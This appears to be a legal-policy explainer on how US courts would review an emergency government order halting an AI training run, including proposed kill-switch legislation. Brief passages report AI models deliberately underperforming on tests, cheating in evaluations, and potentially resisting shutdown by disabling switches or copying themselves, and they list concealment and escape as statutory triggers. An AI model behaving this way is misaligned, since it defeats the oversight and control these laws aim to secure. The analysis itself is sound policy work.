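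Classified evidence would help the government further. In WuXi's case the Pentagon had identified no classified intelligence, so Boasberg could check every reason against its source. He contrasted this with *Strait Shipbrokers v. Blinken* (2021), in which another judge in Washington refused an injunction against sanctions. The record there may have been dense and partly classified, officials were still declassifying material, and the judge thought it unwise to second-guess them at a hurried preliminary hearing. A judge might react the same way to a halt based on classified measurements, and declassifying them would prolong the halt.

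The government still has to show its evidence to the judge, who can read it in private. In California, the Pentagon put its whole record on the public docket, which made it hard to argue that secrecy had prevented it from giving Anthropic notice.

### Evidence of retaliation

A developer would have a much stronger case if it could prove that officials wanted to punish it. The government would then have to prove that it would have issued the same order anyway, and Lin stressed that showing it *could* have done so is not enough. In the Ninth Circuit, a likely violation of free speech rights also counts as irreparable harm, so the developer would not need to rely on its financial accounts to show such harm. Judges also have less reason to defer to an official's expertise if they think the official is hiding the real motive.

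The D.C. Circuit gave the same accusation of retaliation much less weight in April, because Anthropic was still speaking freely. Lin had held that a company can win even if it keeps speaking, as long as the punishment would silence an ordinary speaker. The choice of court could therefore matter more in retaliation cases than in other cases.

Hostile remarks do not always defeat an order. Lin distinguished a 2026 Ninth Circuit case about federal employee unions, in which the hostility appeared in talking points accompanying an executive order. That order had a legitimate security basis, and the appeals court found that the president would have issued it anyway. A halt order based on solid test results could likewise survive an angry post.

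The June order against Anthropic would have been a hard case on this point. Commerce issued it eleven weeks after Lin's injunction, which named Commerce among the agencies it bound, and an official complained to reporters that the company had been dismissive. Anthropic could have argued that the administration was punishing it again. But Amazon's report on the jailbreak gave Commerce a reason unrelated to Anthropic's opinions, and the government would have asked the judge to consider the report before the posts.

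## How quickly a court could act

Courts have suspended federal orders within a day of a challenge, but a developer challenging a halt order would probably wait at least several days, and perhaps a month, for a ruling. When Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's supply-chain label in two courts on March 9, 2026, one granted an injunction after 17 days and the other refused a stay after 30. Neither case concerned a halt order, so they are only an analogy for how long a halt would stay in force.

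### Getting a restraining order under Rule 65

The developer first has to prepare its papers, which took Anthropic five days after the Pentagon's letters arrived. According to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a page in Clearinghouse's database of court cases, Anthropic filed one motion for a TRO, a preliminary injunction and a section 705 stay. Five people from the company gave sworn statements, and its lawyer attached 27 exhibits. A lab that feared a halt could draft much of this in advance.

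Rule 65 lets a judge grant a TRO before the government knows about the lawsuit. This helps when a warning would prompt the other side to do the damage at once. A halt order has usually taken effect already, so the developer would gain little from surprise, and the Justice Department can have a lawyer at a video hearing within a day. Judge Lin scheduled a video hearing for the afternoon after Anthropic sued, and it lasted 21 minutes.

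A judge who issues a TRO without notice must explain in the order why the harm is irreparable and why the government was not heard, according to *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*. The order can usually last up to 28 days, including one extension, unless the government agrees to more. The rule sets this limit for orders issued without notice, but judges often follow it after a hearing too.

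The developer must use that time to seek a preliminary injunction. After a TRO without notice, the judge must hear the injunction motion "at the earliest possible time", ahead of almost all other matters, and must dissolve the TRO if the developer does not pursue the motion. Judges can also treat a TRO motion as a request for a preliminary injunction, or skip the TRO, as Lin did.

Rule 65 also lets a judge combine the injunction hearing with the trial. This could suit a halt case, because the same experts would otherwise testify twice about the same model. Lin did not do this, but she still reached a final judgment 171 days after Anthropic sued.

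An injunction must describe in reasonable detail what it forbids, and it binds only the parties, their staff and people acting with them, once they have actual notice of it. An injunction against Commerce might therefore not stop another department from issuing its own halt under a different statute. Lin's injunction covered 17 agencies, but she left out the Executive Office of the President because Anthropic had no evidence that the office had acted on the president's directive.

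An injunction might not stop the same agency from issuing a second halt through the proper procedure. In a separate order issued with Lin's opinion, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) left the government free to take any lawful action that had been available to it on February 27.

### Emergency appeals and administrative stays

The losing side can immediately appeal a decision to grant or refuse a preliminary injunction. It generally cannot appeal a TRO, because a TRO is supposed to end before an appeals court could do much about it. But the government avoided this limit in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Department of Education v. California* (2025).

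The Department of Education had canceled more than 100 teacher-training grants. Eight states sued on March 6, 2025, and on March 10, after a two-hour hearing, a judge in Massachusetts issued a temporary restraining order (TRO) that kept the grants funded. He later extended it to April 7. He and the First Circuit refused to suspend the TRO, so the government applied to the Supreme Court on March 26. The Court voted 5–4 to suspend it on April 4.

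The majority treated the TRO as an appealable injunction because it had "many of the hallmarks" of one and the government had strongly challenged its legal basis. It also thought that the trial judge probably lacked the power to order the payments, and that the government was unlikely to recover money it had paid out. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, arguing that the exception for treating a TRO as appealable was meant for orders that might last indefinitely, and this one had three days left.

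By analogy, a developer that wins a TRO can't rely on keeping it for even 14 days. Government lawyers would argue that a finished training run, like spent grant money, is hard to take back. The majority also noted that no grantee had promised to return the money if it lost and that the trial judge had required no bond. A developer might do better if it offered a similar assurance at the start, such as a promise to delete whatever it trained under the TRO if it lost the case.

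A party that wants a ruling suspended normally asks the trial judge first, then the appeals court, and then the Supreme Court justice assigned to that region, who can act alone or refer the request to the full Court. Each court may take days to decide, but in the meantime it can issue an administrative stay, which briefly suspends the ruling while the judges read the papers. An appeals court can do this within hours, before forming a view on who should win. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote in *United States v. Texas* (2024) that such a stay should last no longer than the court needs to decide the request intelligently, but there is no fixed limit.

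An administrative stay would be the government's fastest way to stop a run that a trial judge had just allowed to restart. In past cases, the government took seven days to appeal Lin's injunction and, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice of Appeal* (2020), 11 days to appeal the 2020 ruling on TikTok. It would presumably move faster if officials believed a model was dangerous.

### How long nine challenges took

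The table shows the number of days from the lawsuit or petition to the first ruling on interim relief. The selection leans toward well-known cases, so readers can't infer a success rate from the number of wins.

| Challenge | Filed | First ruling | Days | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA vaccine standard | Nov. 5, 2021 | Nov. 6, 2021 | 1 | Won a stay; another appeals court lifted it on Dec. 17, and the Supreme Court blocked the standard on Jan. 13, 2022 |
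| Education grants | March 6, 2025 | March 10, 2025 | 4 | Won a TRO; the Supreme Court suspended it on April 4 |
| TikTok | Sept. 18, 2020 | Sept. 27, 2020 | 9 | Won in part |
| Anthropic, San Francisco | March 9, 2026 | March 26, 2026 | 17 | Won an injunction, which took effect a week later |
| WeChat | Aug. 21, 2020 | Sept. 19, 2020 | 29 | Won an injunction |
| Anthropic, D.C. Circuit | March 9, 2026 | April 8, 2026 | 30 | Lost |
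| Xiaomi | Jan. 29, 2021 | March 12, 2021 | 42 | Won an injunction |
| WuXi AppTec | June 11, 2026 | Aug. 7, 2026 | 57 | Won an injunction |
| *L.C. v. Trump* | Feb. 25, 2026 | May 13, 2026 | 77 | Won an injunction |

The one-day ruling was unusual. The Fifth Circuit stayed the vaccine standard the day after the agency published it and told the government to respond afterward. Because opponents had sued in many circuits and the law required one court to hear all the challenges, the case then moved to the Sixth Circuit, which lifted the stay. The employers got the fastest ruling in the table but still needed a ruling from the Supreme Court ten weeks after they first sued.

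The count for WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, overstates how long the court took. President Trump's order banned "transactions" with the app from September 20, 2020, but the Commerce Department didn't define the term until September 18. The plaintiffs filed a new motion that same day, and a magistrate judge heard it on Saturday, September 19, and blocked the ban before it could start (U.S. WeChat Users Alliance, 2020).

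*L.C. v. Trump* took the longest. The husband and daughter of Francesca Albanese, a United Nations human rights expert, challenged US sanctions against her and asked for an injunction the day they sued. According to Clearinghouse's *L.C. v. Trump* (2026), the judge let both sides propose a schedule and set the hearing for April 1. He ruled six weeks after that date. The sanctions were already hurting the family, but they had been in force since July 2025 and no new deadline was approaching. In *L.C. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia waived security entirely.

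### What makes a judge move faster

Courts seem to act fastest when they face a deadline. TikTok asked for an injunction on September 23, 2020, against a ban on new downloads that would start at 11:59 p.m. on September 27. Judge Carl Nichols heard argument and ruled that same day, a Sunday. His order in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2020) was limited to the imminent ban, and refused "at this time" to block four further prohibitions that would not start until November. In Xiaomi's case, the judge ruled three days before investment restrictions on the Chinese phone maker were due to begin, according to Morrison Foerster (2021).

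A halt that takes effect on receipt sets no deadline for the court to rule, although the developer loses money from the first hour. Its lawyers would do well to give the judge another date, such as when its data center lease ends or when a startup will miss payroll. They would need documents to prove the date, since a judge will be wary of a deadline that the developer could easily move.

The government can also speed up a case by refusing to hold off on further action. Lin first suggested a hearing on April 3, Piedmont Exedra reported. Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, wanted an earlier date, partly because officials might retaliate again before then. Lin asked the government's lawyer to promise no new action against the company. He declined, and she moved the hearing up to March 24. In a halt case, a government that wanted more time could offer not to enforce the order until the hearing.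 It probably wouldn't do so if it thought the model was dangerous, and its refusal would give the developer a good argument for an early hearing.

A court can rule more quickly on an order with no legal basis, such as Hegseth's ban on contractors' business with Anthropic. A judge can decide the matter in an afternoon without learning how a model works. Naming a plausible statute in the halt letter therefore gives an agency a defense and more time before a ruling.

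### What slows a court down

Technical disputes are likely to be the biggest source of delay. In a halt case, the parties might disagree about whether a half-trained model can break into networks and whether the finished model would be much more capable. Each side would want its own experts to test the model, but the developer has the only copy, so the judge might first have to decide who gets access and under what security. The D.C. Circuit ordered full briefing even on the narrower question of how Anthropic could change Claude after delivery.

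Classified evidence would add to the delay. Federal judges can read it without a security clearance, but their clerks and the developer's lawyers need one. Showing the evidence to the judge alone is faster but leaves nobody to point out the government's mistakes. Material that is confidential but not classified is easier to handle and does not always slow a case much. In TikTok's case, part of the record was sealed, and Nichols still ruled four days after the motion. He also sealed his opinion and gave the parties until 11 a.m. the next day to say whether he could release it.

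If the developer must go straight to an appeals court, at least two of three judges have to agree to grant a stay. The rules also normally require the developer to ask the agency first, unless that would be impracticable. In the Washington case, Anthropic filed its stay motion late on March 11. The D.C. Circuit gave the government until March 19 to respond and Anthropic until March 23 to reply, then denied the motion 16 days after the reply deadline.

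The government also suggested in that case that the review statute left the court no power to grant a stay. The judges refused the stay anyway, so they did not need to decide the point. If the government is right, a developer halted under a similarly worded statute could not get interim relief from that court, however strong its case, and would have to ask for a faster final ruling.

### A calendar for a hypothetical halt

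Suppose a developer receives a letter one evening ordering it to stop a training run immediately, and sues the next day. The calendar below takes its intervals from three cases above: the education grants case for the fast path, Anthropic's San Francisco case for the middle path, and Anthropic's D.C. Circuit case for the path where the court refuses relief.

| Day | Fast path | Middle path | Relief refused |
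|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Developer saves the run and stops | Developer saves the run and stops | Developer saves the run and stops |
| 1–3 | Sues and asks for a TRO | Sues; judge skips the TRO and schedules an injunction hearing | Petitions an appeals court and asks for a stay |
| 5 | Judge grants a TRO and training resumes | Waiting | Waiting |
| 16–19 | Judge extends the TRO | Hearing on day 16; injunction on day 18, delayed for a week | Waiting |
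| 23–25 | Injunction hearing | Injunction takes effect and training resumes | Waiting |
| 30–31 | Supreme Court suspends the TRO and training stops again | Training continues | Court refuses a stay but speeds up the case |
| 72 | Appeal continues | Training continues | Oral argument |
| 201 | Appeal continues | Training continues | Court rules for the government |

On the fast path, training continues for 25 days before the Supreme Court intervenes. A run with three weeks left would finish in that time, so government lawyers would surely go to an appeals court on day 5 to ask for an administrative stay. If the court granted one that afternoon, engineers might have to stop the chips just after restarting them.

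The middle option includes the same week-long delay that Anthropic accepted in San Francisco. A company with an idle data center should probably object to the delay, but a judge worried about safety might insist on it anyway.

If the court refuses relief, the developer loses more than six months even when the court moves quickly. By then rivals may have released better models, and the developer might rather start a new training run than finish the old one.

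### What the idle chips would cost

The developer's loss depends mainly on the number of chips and their hourly price. If the run uses 100,000 chips and each costs $3 an hour, a round figure chosen for illustration, the developer loses $300,000 an hour, or $7.2 million a day.

At that rate the halt costs $36 million by day 5, when training resumes on the fast path, and $180 million by day 25, when it resumes on the middle path. It costs about $223 million by day 31, when the appeals court refuses a stay, and nearly $1.45 billion by day 201. Halving either the number of chips or the price would halve each figure.

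The last figure is unrealistic, because no company would leave that many chips idle for six months. Unless the order forbade it, the developer would use them to serve customers or run smaller experiments, and government lawyers would ask what that work had earned. A sworn statement that counted the full price of every chip as a loss from the halt would be easy to attack. The estimate also leaves out salaries and the value of being first to release a better model.

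### Obeying the order in the meantime

A lawsuit does not suspend a halt order. Until a court suspends it, a developer that keeps training risks penalties that depend heavily on the statute. Under the Export Control Reform Act, a person who willfully violates an order faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Commerce can also impose civil fines and bar a company from exporting. Under the Defense Production Act, the maximum for a willful violation is one year in prison and a $10,000 fine. A large lab could easily pay that fine, but its executives would still have to consider the risk of prison.

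A developer prosecuted for ignoring an agency's order can usually argue that the order was illegal, but Congress can take that defense away. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of men who had sold beef above the wartime price limit. They could not challenge the limit at their criminal trial because Congress had created a separate court for such challenges, with a filing deadline, and they had not gone to that court. A developer halted under a statute with an exclusive review procedure should therefore file its petition on time.

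Heavy penalties can also help a developer get an early hearing. The Supreme Court held in *Ex parte Young* (1908) that penalties so severe that a company dares not test a law in court can violate due process. A developer facing a threat like Lutnick's could cite that case to argue that it should not have to break the order first and defend itself later.

Defying a halt order is riskier still if the government gets a judge to enforce it, because the developer would then be disobeying a court. In *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), the Supreme Court upheld contempt convictions against Martin Luther King Jr. and other civil rights leaders who had marched despite an injunction. The majority held that they should have asked a court to lift the injunction before marching, even though it may well have been unconstitutional. Officials who ignore an injunction blocking a halt order can also face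 contempt.

A developer can also hurt its case by stopping more than the order requires. In the education case, the Supreme Court reasoned that the states could afford to keep their programs running, so any irreparable harm from closing them would be "of their own making". The government could have made a similar argument in June about Anthropic cutting off its American users, although the company had no way to separate them from foreign users that evening. A developer ordered to stop one training run would not have that excuse for shutting down its other work.

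## The view that Congress should write a dedicated emergency procedure

Under present law, an unlawful halt could hold up a developer's work for months, and a court could block a justified one within days because the government relied on the wrong statute. Supporters of a dedicated procedure argue that this serves neither safety nor developers.

If officials discovered a dangerous training run today, they would have to guess which old law a judge might accept, and a restraining order against the halt could let a short run finish before the case was decided. Officials also have a reason to pick the statute with the weakest court review, such as the export law, even if it fits badly. If a developer quietly agrees to pause instead, a court may never rule. Even Anthropic, the target of the June order, asked for a statutory process rather than for the government to have no power to halt.

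Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, offers some evidence that the legal authority to stop an AI system is often missing. He had two language models from rival labs independently code about 1,400 incidents from a public database of AI harms, and kept 1,213 for analysis. In about 80% of those, nothing stopped the system. In 632 cases, a stop was possible but something required for it was missing, and in 506 of these the missing element was legal authority.

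That figure comes mostly from deepfakes, fraud and similar harms, and his coding rules counted harmful content on platforms as a legal gap. The pattern reverses among AI agents, where legal authority was missing in five cases and the technical means were missing in 30. For the systems a halt order would most likely target, his data supports a duty to build a working off switch more than a new power to order its use.

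### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu said the federal government needed "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security would issue the order through the director of CISA, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred, meaning one of four things:

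- the AI system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it did something its developer or operator did not intend, and this killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage;
- it concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it escaped control, for example by pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

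None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". If one does count, the Secretary could order a proportionate response, from suspending particular accounts to shutting the system down.

The bill covers systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, but only if the company offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A rich startup training its first model would therefore be exempt, though the Secretary could change the definitions by rule.

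The trigger fits neither of the events that made halt orders a public issue in 2026. In June, Amazon's researchers got past a model's safeguards, but the model had not escaped anyone's control. The July attack on Hugging Face, which the sponsors cited, began in an internal test. The government would argue that breaking into an outside company is not structured testing, and the bill's definition of red-teaming does require a controlled environment. OpenAI could answer that "other structured testing" has no such requirement. The text on Lieu's website is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the attack, which may explain why the trigger fits poorly.

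The bill does not mention training either. The Secretary might argue that "shut down such technology" includes a half-trained model, but a developer would ask why Congress had left out the word "training." California's S.B. 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown, which it expressly defined to include the training run.

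Under the bill, a developer would get no notice or hearing before the order. The Secretary would have to explain the decision to Congress in a report, but not to the developer. The developer would have to preserve the model's weights and its operating data, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The order would have no expiry date, and the bill sets no conditions for restarting.

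The developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. Silence would count as a refusal, and the order would stay in force during the review. The developer could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. The court would have no deadline to rule, but the bill does not exclude the APA, so the developer could seek a stay and argue that the order was arbitrary. The developer would be in a much better position than under the export law.

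Asking for reconsideration could be a mistake, however. The D.C. Circuit held in *Clifton Power Corp. v. FERC* (2002) that a party with a pending request for reconsideration cannot yet seek review of the same order. A developer that used the 48-hour petition might therefore have to wait up to a week to ask for a stay.

Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. Other violations carry penalties of up to $2 million a day, and the bill has no prison terms. The $20 million maximum is nearly three times the daily cost of leaving the chips idle in the hypothetical 100,000-chip run. A company a few days from finishing a very valuable model might still be tempted to pay, but the Attorney General could also ask a district court to enforce the order.

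Perez reported in early October that the bill, H.R. 9917, had one cosponsor and was before a House subcommittee. It will expire if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January. A failed bill could also weaken the legal position of an agency that relied on older laws, because in *West Virginia v. EPA* the Supreme Court counted Congress's repeated refusal to enact similar programs against the EPA.

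### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a much broader bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, on September 23. It would outlaw systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Development of other advanced AI would pause until a new federal department had rules in place. Companies would then have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

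Because Congress would impose the pause, the dispute over agency power would largely disappear. The APA does not apply to Congress, and due process does not entitle each company to a hearing before Congress passes a general law. A developer would have to rely on constitutional claims, the best of which is probably vagueness. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty". A criminal law must give fair warning of what it forbids, and lawyers could argue at length about which models already match people across a broad range of tasks.

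The usual disputes would return once the department began ruling on individual models. The sponsors' summary describes no hearing, deadline or court review for those rulings, so the APA would have to supply them.

Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several employees of leading labs endorsed the bill but that it faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress. The bill has not become law. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that had endorsed the AI Kill Switch Act, told Roll Call that "a more measured approach" was needed.

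### Seven binding stops in forty instruments

Other governments offer few models. Perez collected forty instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI, including statutes, treaties, technical standards and companies' own safety policies. He looked for three kinds of binding requirement: an official's power to order a halt, a private party's duty to carry one out, and a duty to build in the capacity to stop. Seven instruments had at least one. They are the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean statutes and Vietnam's AI law. Only the EU law, Vietnam's law and one Korean statute provide a way to stop a running AI system. The others mostly suspend a service or someone's right to use it.

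None of the seven fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system can restart. For example, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to halt in a "safe state" but does not define that term.

The ratio of seven to forty is a little misleading, because thirteen of the forty are state laws about companion chatbots that address the same problem, and another twelve are international texts, standards or company policies, most of which are not binding. Of the remaining fifteen, seven contain a binding stop. Perez also left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, and he acknowledges that his list is probably incomplete. He read some of the Chinese and Vietnamese texts in translation. He studies AI that is already running, so his conclusions apply to training only by analogy.

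He proposes that whoever controls a point where an AI agent can be stopped should have to maintain the means of stopping it. Those points include the model, its connections to other software, the servers, the chips and the power supply. In an emergency, an agency could order cloud companies and other infrastructure providers to interrupt specified activity when necessary to prevent serious, imminent harm. Such an order could matter for a training run if the developer rented its chips and would not or could not stop.

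Each order would give reasons and expire after a short period unless the agency showed that the order was still necessary. It would also specify the conditions for restarting and who certifies that the developer has met them. Outside evaluators would have an enforceable right to inspect models and contest the developer's findings. In case a stop fails, Perez recommends measures such as manual controls on equipment and a delay before an agent's riskiest actions become irreversible. He does not say how soon an order should expire or how quickly a court should rule.

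### Who decides, and on what evidence

Congress could let an agency issue a halt order itself or make it ask a judge first. A judge has no stake in the agency's policy and can test the evidence before anyone loses money. But a hearing takes time, and a leak could prompt someone to copy the model's weights. As a compromise, surveillance law lets the Attorney General authorize emergency wiretaps for foreign intelligence but requires an application to a court within seven days.

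The evidence threshold is harder to choose. Requiring a past incident, as the AI Kill Switch Act does, gives a court something definite to check, but officials couldn't act before the first incident, which might be the catastrophe itself. A threshold of serious and imminent harm lets them act earlier, based on a forecast. Congress could instead name a test result that justifies a halt, such as a half-trained model breaking into a well-defended network, so that developers know the limit in advance. But tests go out of date, and some models have deliberately underperformed on them.

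Sealed evidence creates a similar tradeoff. Revealing how the government measured a model's hacking ability may help attackers, but the developer needs that information to correct any mistakes. Congress could require an unclassified summary and let lawyers with security clearances read the rest. Judges may welcome such a rule. When the Supreme Court upheld the law against TikTok in January 2025, Justice Gorsuch praised his colleagues for declining to consider classified evidence that the company had not seen.

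### Expiry, deadlines and interim relief

An automatic expiry date makes officials look at the evidence again and keeps a temporary halt from becoming permanent through neglect. The objection is that a danger may outlast the order. The Boeing 737 MAX grounding lasted twenty months, and a two-month limit could have returned the plane to service while it was still unsafe. Short orders can also be harder to challenge, since each may end before a court rules on it. Congress could reduce that problem by barring a second order on the same facts.

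The value of a deadline for review depends on what happens when officials miss it. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the order stays in force if the Secretary misses the deadline, so the developer bears the burden of the delay. If the order lapsed instead, officials would have a much stronger reason to answer, but developers would have a reason to drag out the case, and the public would bear the risk.

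Congress could also stop courts from suspending a halt before they finish reviewing it. The wartime price statute in *Yakus* did this, and the Supreme Court upheld it. The argument for such a limit is strongest for halts on training, because a few weeks of interim relief may be enough to finish a training run. But the limit would also keep an obviously unlawful order in force until final judgment. A narrower rule could allow interim relief only if the developer secured the weights and promised not to release the model.

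### Compensation and restarting

Compensation would make officials more careful and might make developers more willing to stop without contesting the order. It could also make officials too cautious, because a mistaken 14-day halt of the hypothetical run would cost about $100 million in idle chips alone. Paying documented costs but not lost profits would limit the amount owed.

The Constitution probably does not require compensation for most temporary halts. In 1942, the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close to free miners and equipment for more important work. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) that the government owed the owners nothing. Although the case arose from a wartime order, it is one of the nearest precedents for a federal order to stop a lawful business.

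Rules for restarting protect both sides. After battery failures on the Boeing 787 in 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration let the planes fly again once operators had modified the battery system by an approved method, without waiting for the accident investigation to end. An AI developer could similarly resume after fixing a specified fault, if an independent party tested the fix. A fixed list of conditions could miss a new danger, but without one the agency could keep adding demands.

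The halted system also has to be safe. In 2013, firefighters in Quebec shut down a parked oil train's locomotive, as railway instructions directed, which cut off the air supply to its brakes. The train rolled into Lac-Mégantic and killed 47 people, as Perez recounts. A halt order should likewise cover both when the chips stop and who guards the saved weights.

### Testing a sample clause

A clause meant to settle the main disputes might read:

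> The Secretary may order a developer to suspend the training or operation of an AI model if specific evidence shows that the model is likely to cause mass casualties, or comparable damage to critical infrastructure, before a court could hear the developer. The Secretary shall serve written reasons with the order and state what the developer must show to resume. The order lapses after 3 days unless the Secretary asks a district court to confirm it, and after 21 days unless the court confirms it.

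The clause explicitly mentions training, requires no foreign connection, and gives the Secretary a standard to follow, so a challenge to the Secretary's authority based on the major questions doctrine would probably fail. Judges would still decide for themselves what "comparable damage" means.

The clause also avoids most procedural disputes. An order to one developer needs no public comment, and the developer would get reasons at once and a hearing within three weeks. If a model would become dangerous only on its release in six months, the Secretary could not use the clause, because a court would have time to hear the developer first. But if every large lab received the same letter, the labs could again dispute whether the letters amounted to a rule.

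The clause would change review the most. The government would have to go to court and prove its case, and the developer would not need to show irreparable harm. The gain in speed would be modest if the court already moved as fast as Judge Lin did. In the hypothetical case, idle chips would cost about $151 million over 21 days, compared with $180 million at Judge Lin's pace. The clause would save far more in a court that took six months. If the judge could not settle a technical dispute in 21 days, the order would lapse even if the model was dangerous.

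The clause would probably not have covered the June jailbreak or the July attack, since neither came close to causing mass casualties. A threshold of "serious harm to computer systems" might cover both, but it would also cover many ordinary releases of models that can write code. No wording avoids this problem entirely, so Congress would have to decide whether covering too little or too much is worse.

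### The European Union's power over models

The European Commission already has part of such a power. As Perez notes, Article 93(1)(c) of the AI Act lets the Commission "request" that a provider limit access to a general-purpose model, take it off the market or recall it. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power applies to the European market, so it would not stop a training run in Texas.

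The provider normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts. In urgent cases the Commission can act first, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and review the measure promptly. The US Supreme Court has accepted similar procedures for mines and banks.

A provider can challenge the decision in the EU's General Court, but suing does not suspend it. To get a suspension, the provider must show a plausible legal case and urgency, meaning that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment. The court then weighs the interests on both sides. The court's president can grant a temporary suspension, much like a TRO, before hearing from the Commission.

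The test resembles the American one, but EU courts usually regard financial loss as reparable because a company can sue the Union for damages, though damages are hard to win. Exceptions include losses that threaten the company's survival. A large lab might therefore fail to show irreparable harm from idle chips in Luxembourg, even if the same losses could qualify in California.

Showing irreparable harm may not be enough to win a suspension either. In 2023 the president of the EU's General Court suspended Amazon's duty to publish an archive of its advertisements. The vice-president of the EU's highest court overturned that suspension in March 2024, accepting that Amazon would probably suffer serious and irreparable harm but holding that the public interest in the law outweighed that harm.

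### Objections that better drafting may not answer

A clear statute would make it easier for a hostile administration to act against a lab it dislikes. The Pentagon lost before Judge Lin partly because it had stretched a law about sabotage. An official with express power to halt models could instead target a disfavored lab by citing a real incident. This might be easy under the AI Kill Switch Act, which sets no minimum level of harm for concealment or loss of control. According to Perez, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in July that every frontier model it tested had tried to cheat. The bill doesn't count behavior in tests, but it could cover similar behavior in a customer's office.

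Supporters can reply that officials already improvise such powers, with fewer limits. Congress could also require the agency to explain why equally capable rival models may keep running. That would help a court spot a pretext. But judges may also defer more to an official when Congress has clearly granted the power.

Mistaken halts would hurt people other than the developer. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raised the concern that businesses' operations could be interrupted if a model they relied on was shut down. The bill partly addresses this by directing the Secretary to consider lesser measures, such as moving customers to an earlier version. The harm can also outlast the order. Perez notes that after the deepwater drilling moratorium, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drillers later went bankrupt.

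A halt order might also fail in practice. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* warned that models can resist a shutdown by disabling the switch or copying themselves elsewhere. The legal power to order a halt is of little use unless someone has checked that the developer can stop the system.

The Constitution would still limit any procedure Congress wrote. Congress could shorten a hearing but not abolish due process, and a developer punished for its opinions could still sue under the First Amendment. Congress also can't pass a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named person or company without a trial. A law can name a company without violating this ban, since the D.C. Circuit held in 2024 that the law naming TikTok was not a punishment. A clause that made the Secretary's decision final and told judges to confirm every order would invite its own challenge, because the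 Constitution gives courts the power to decide cases.
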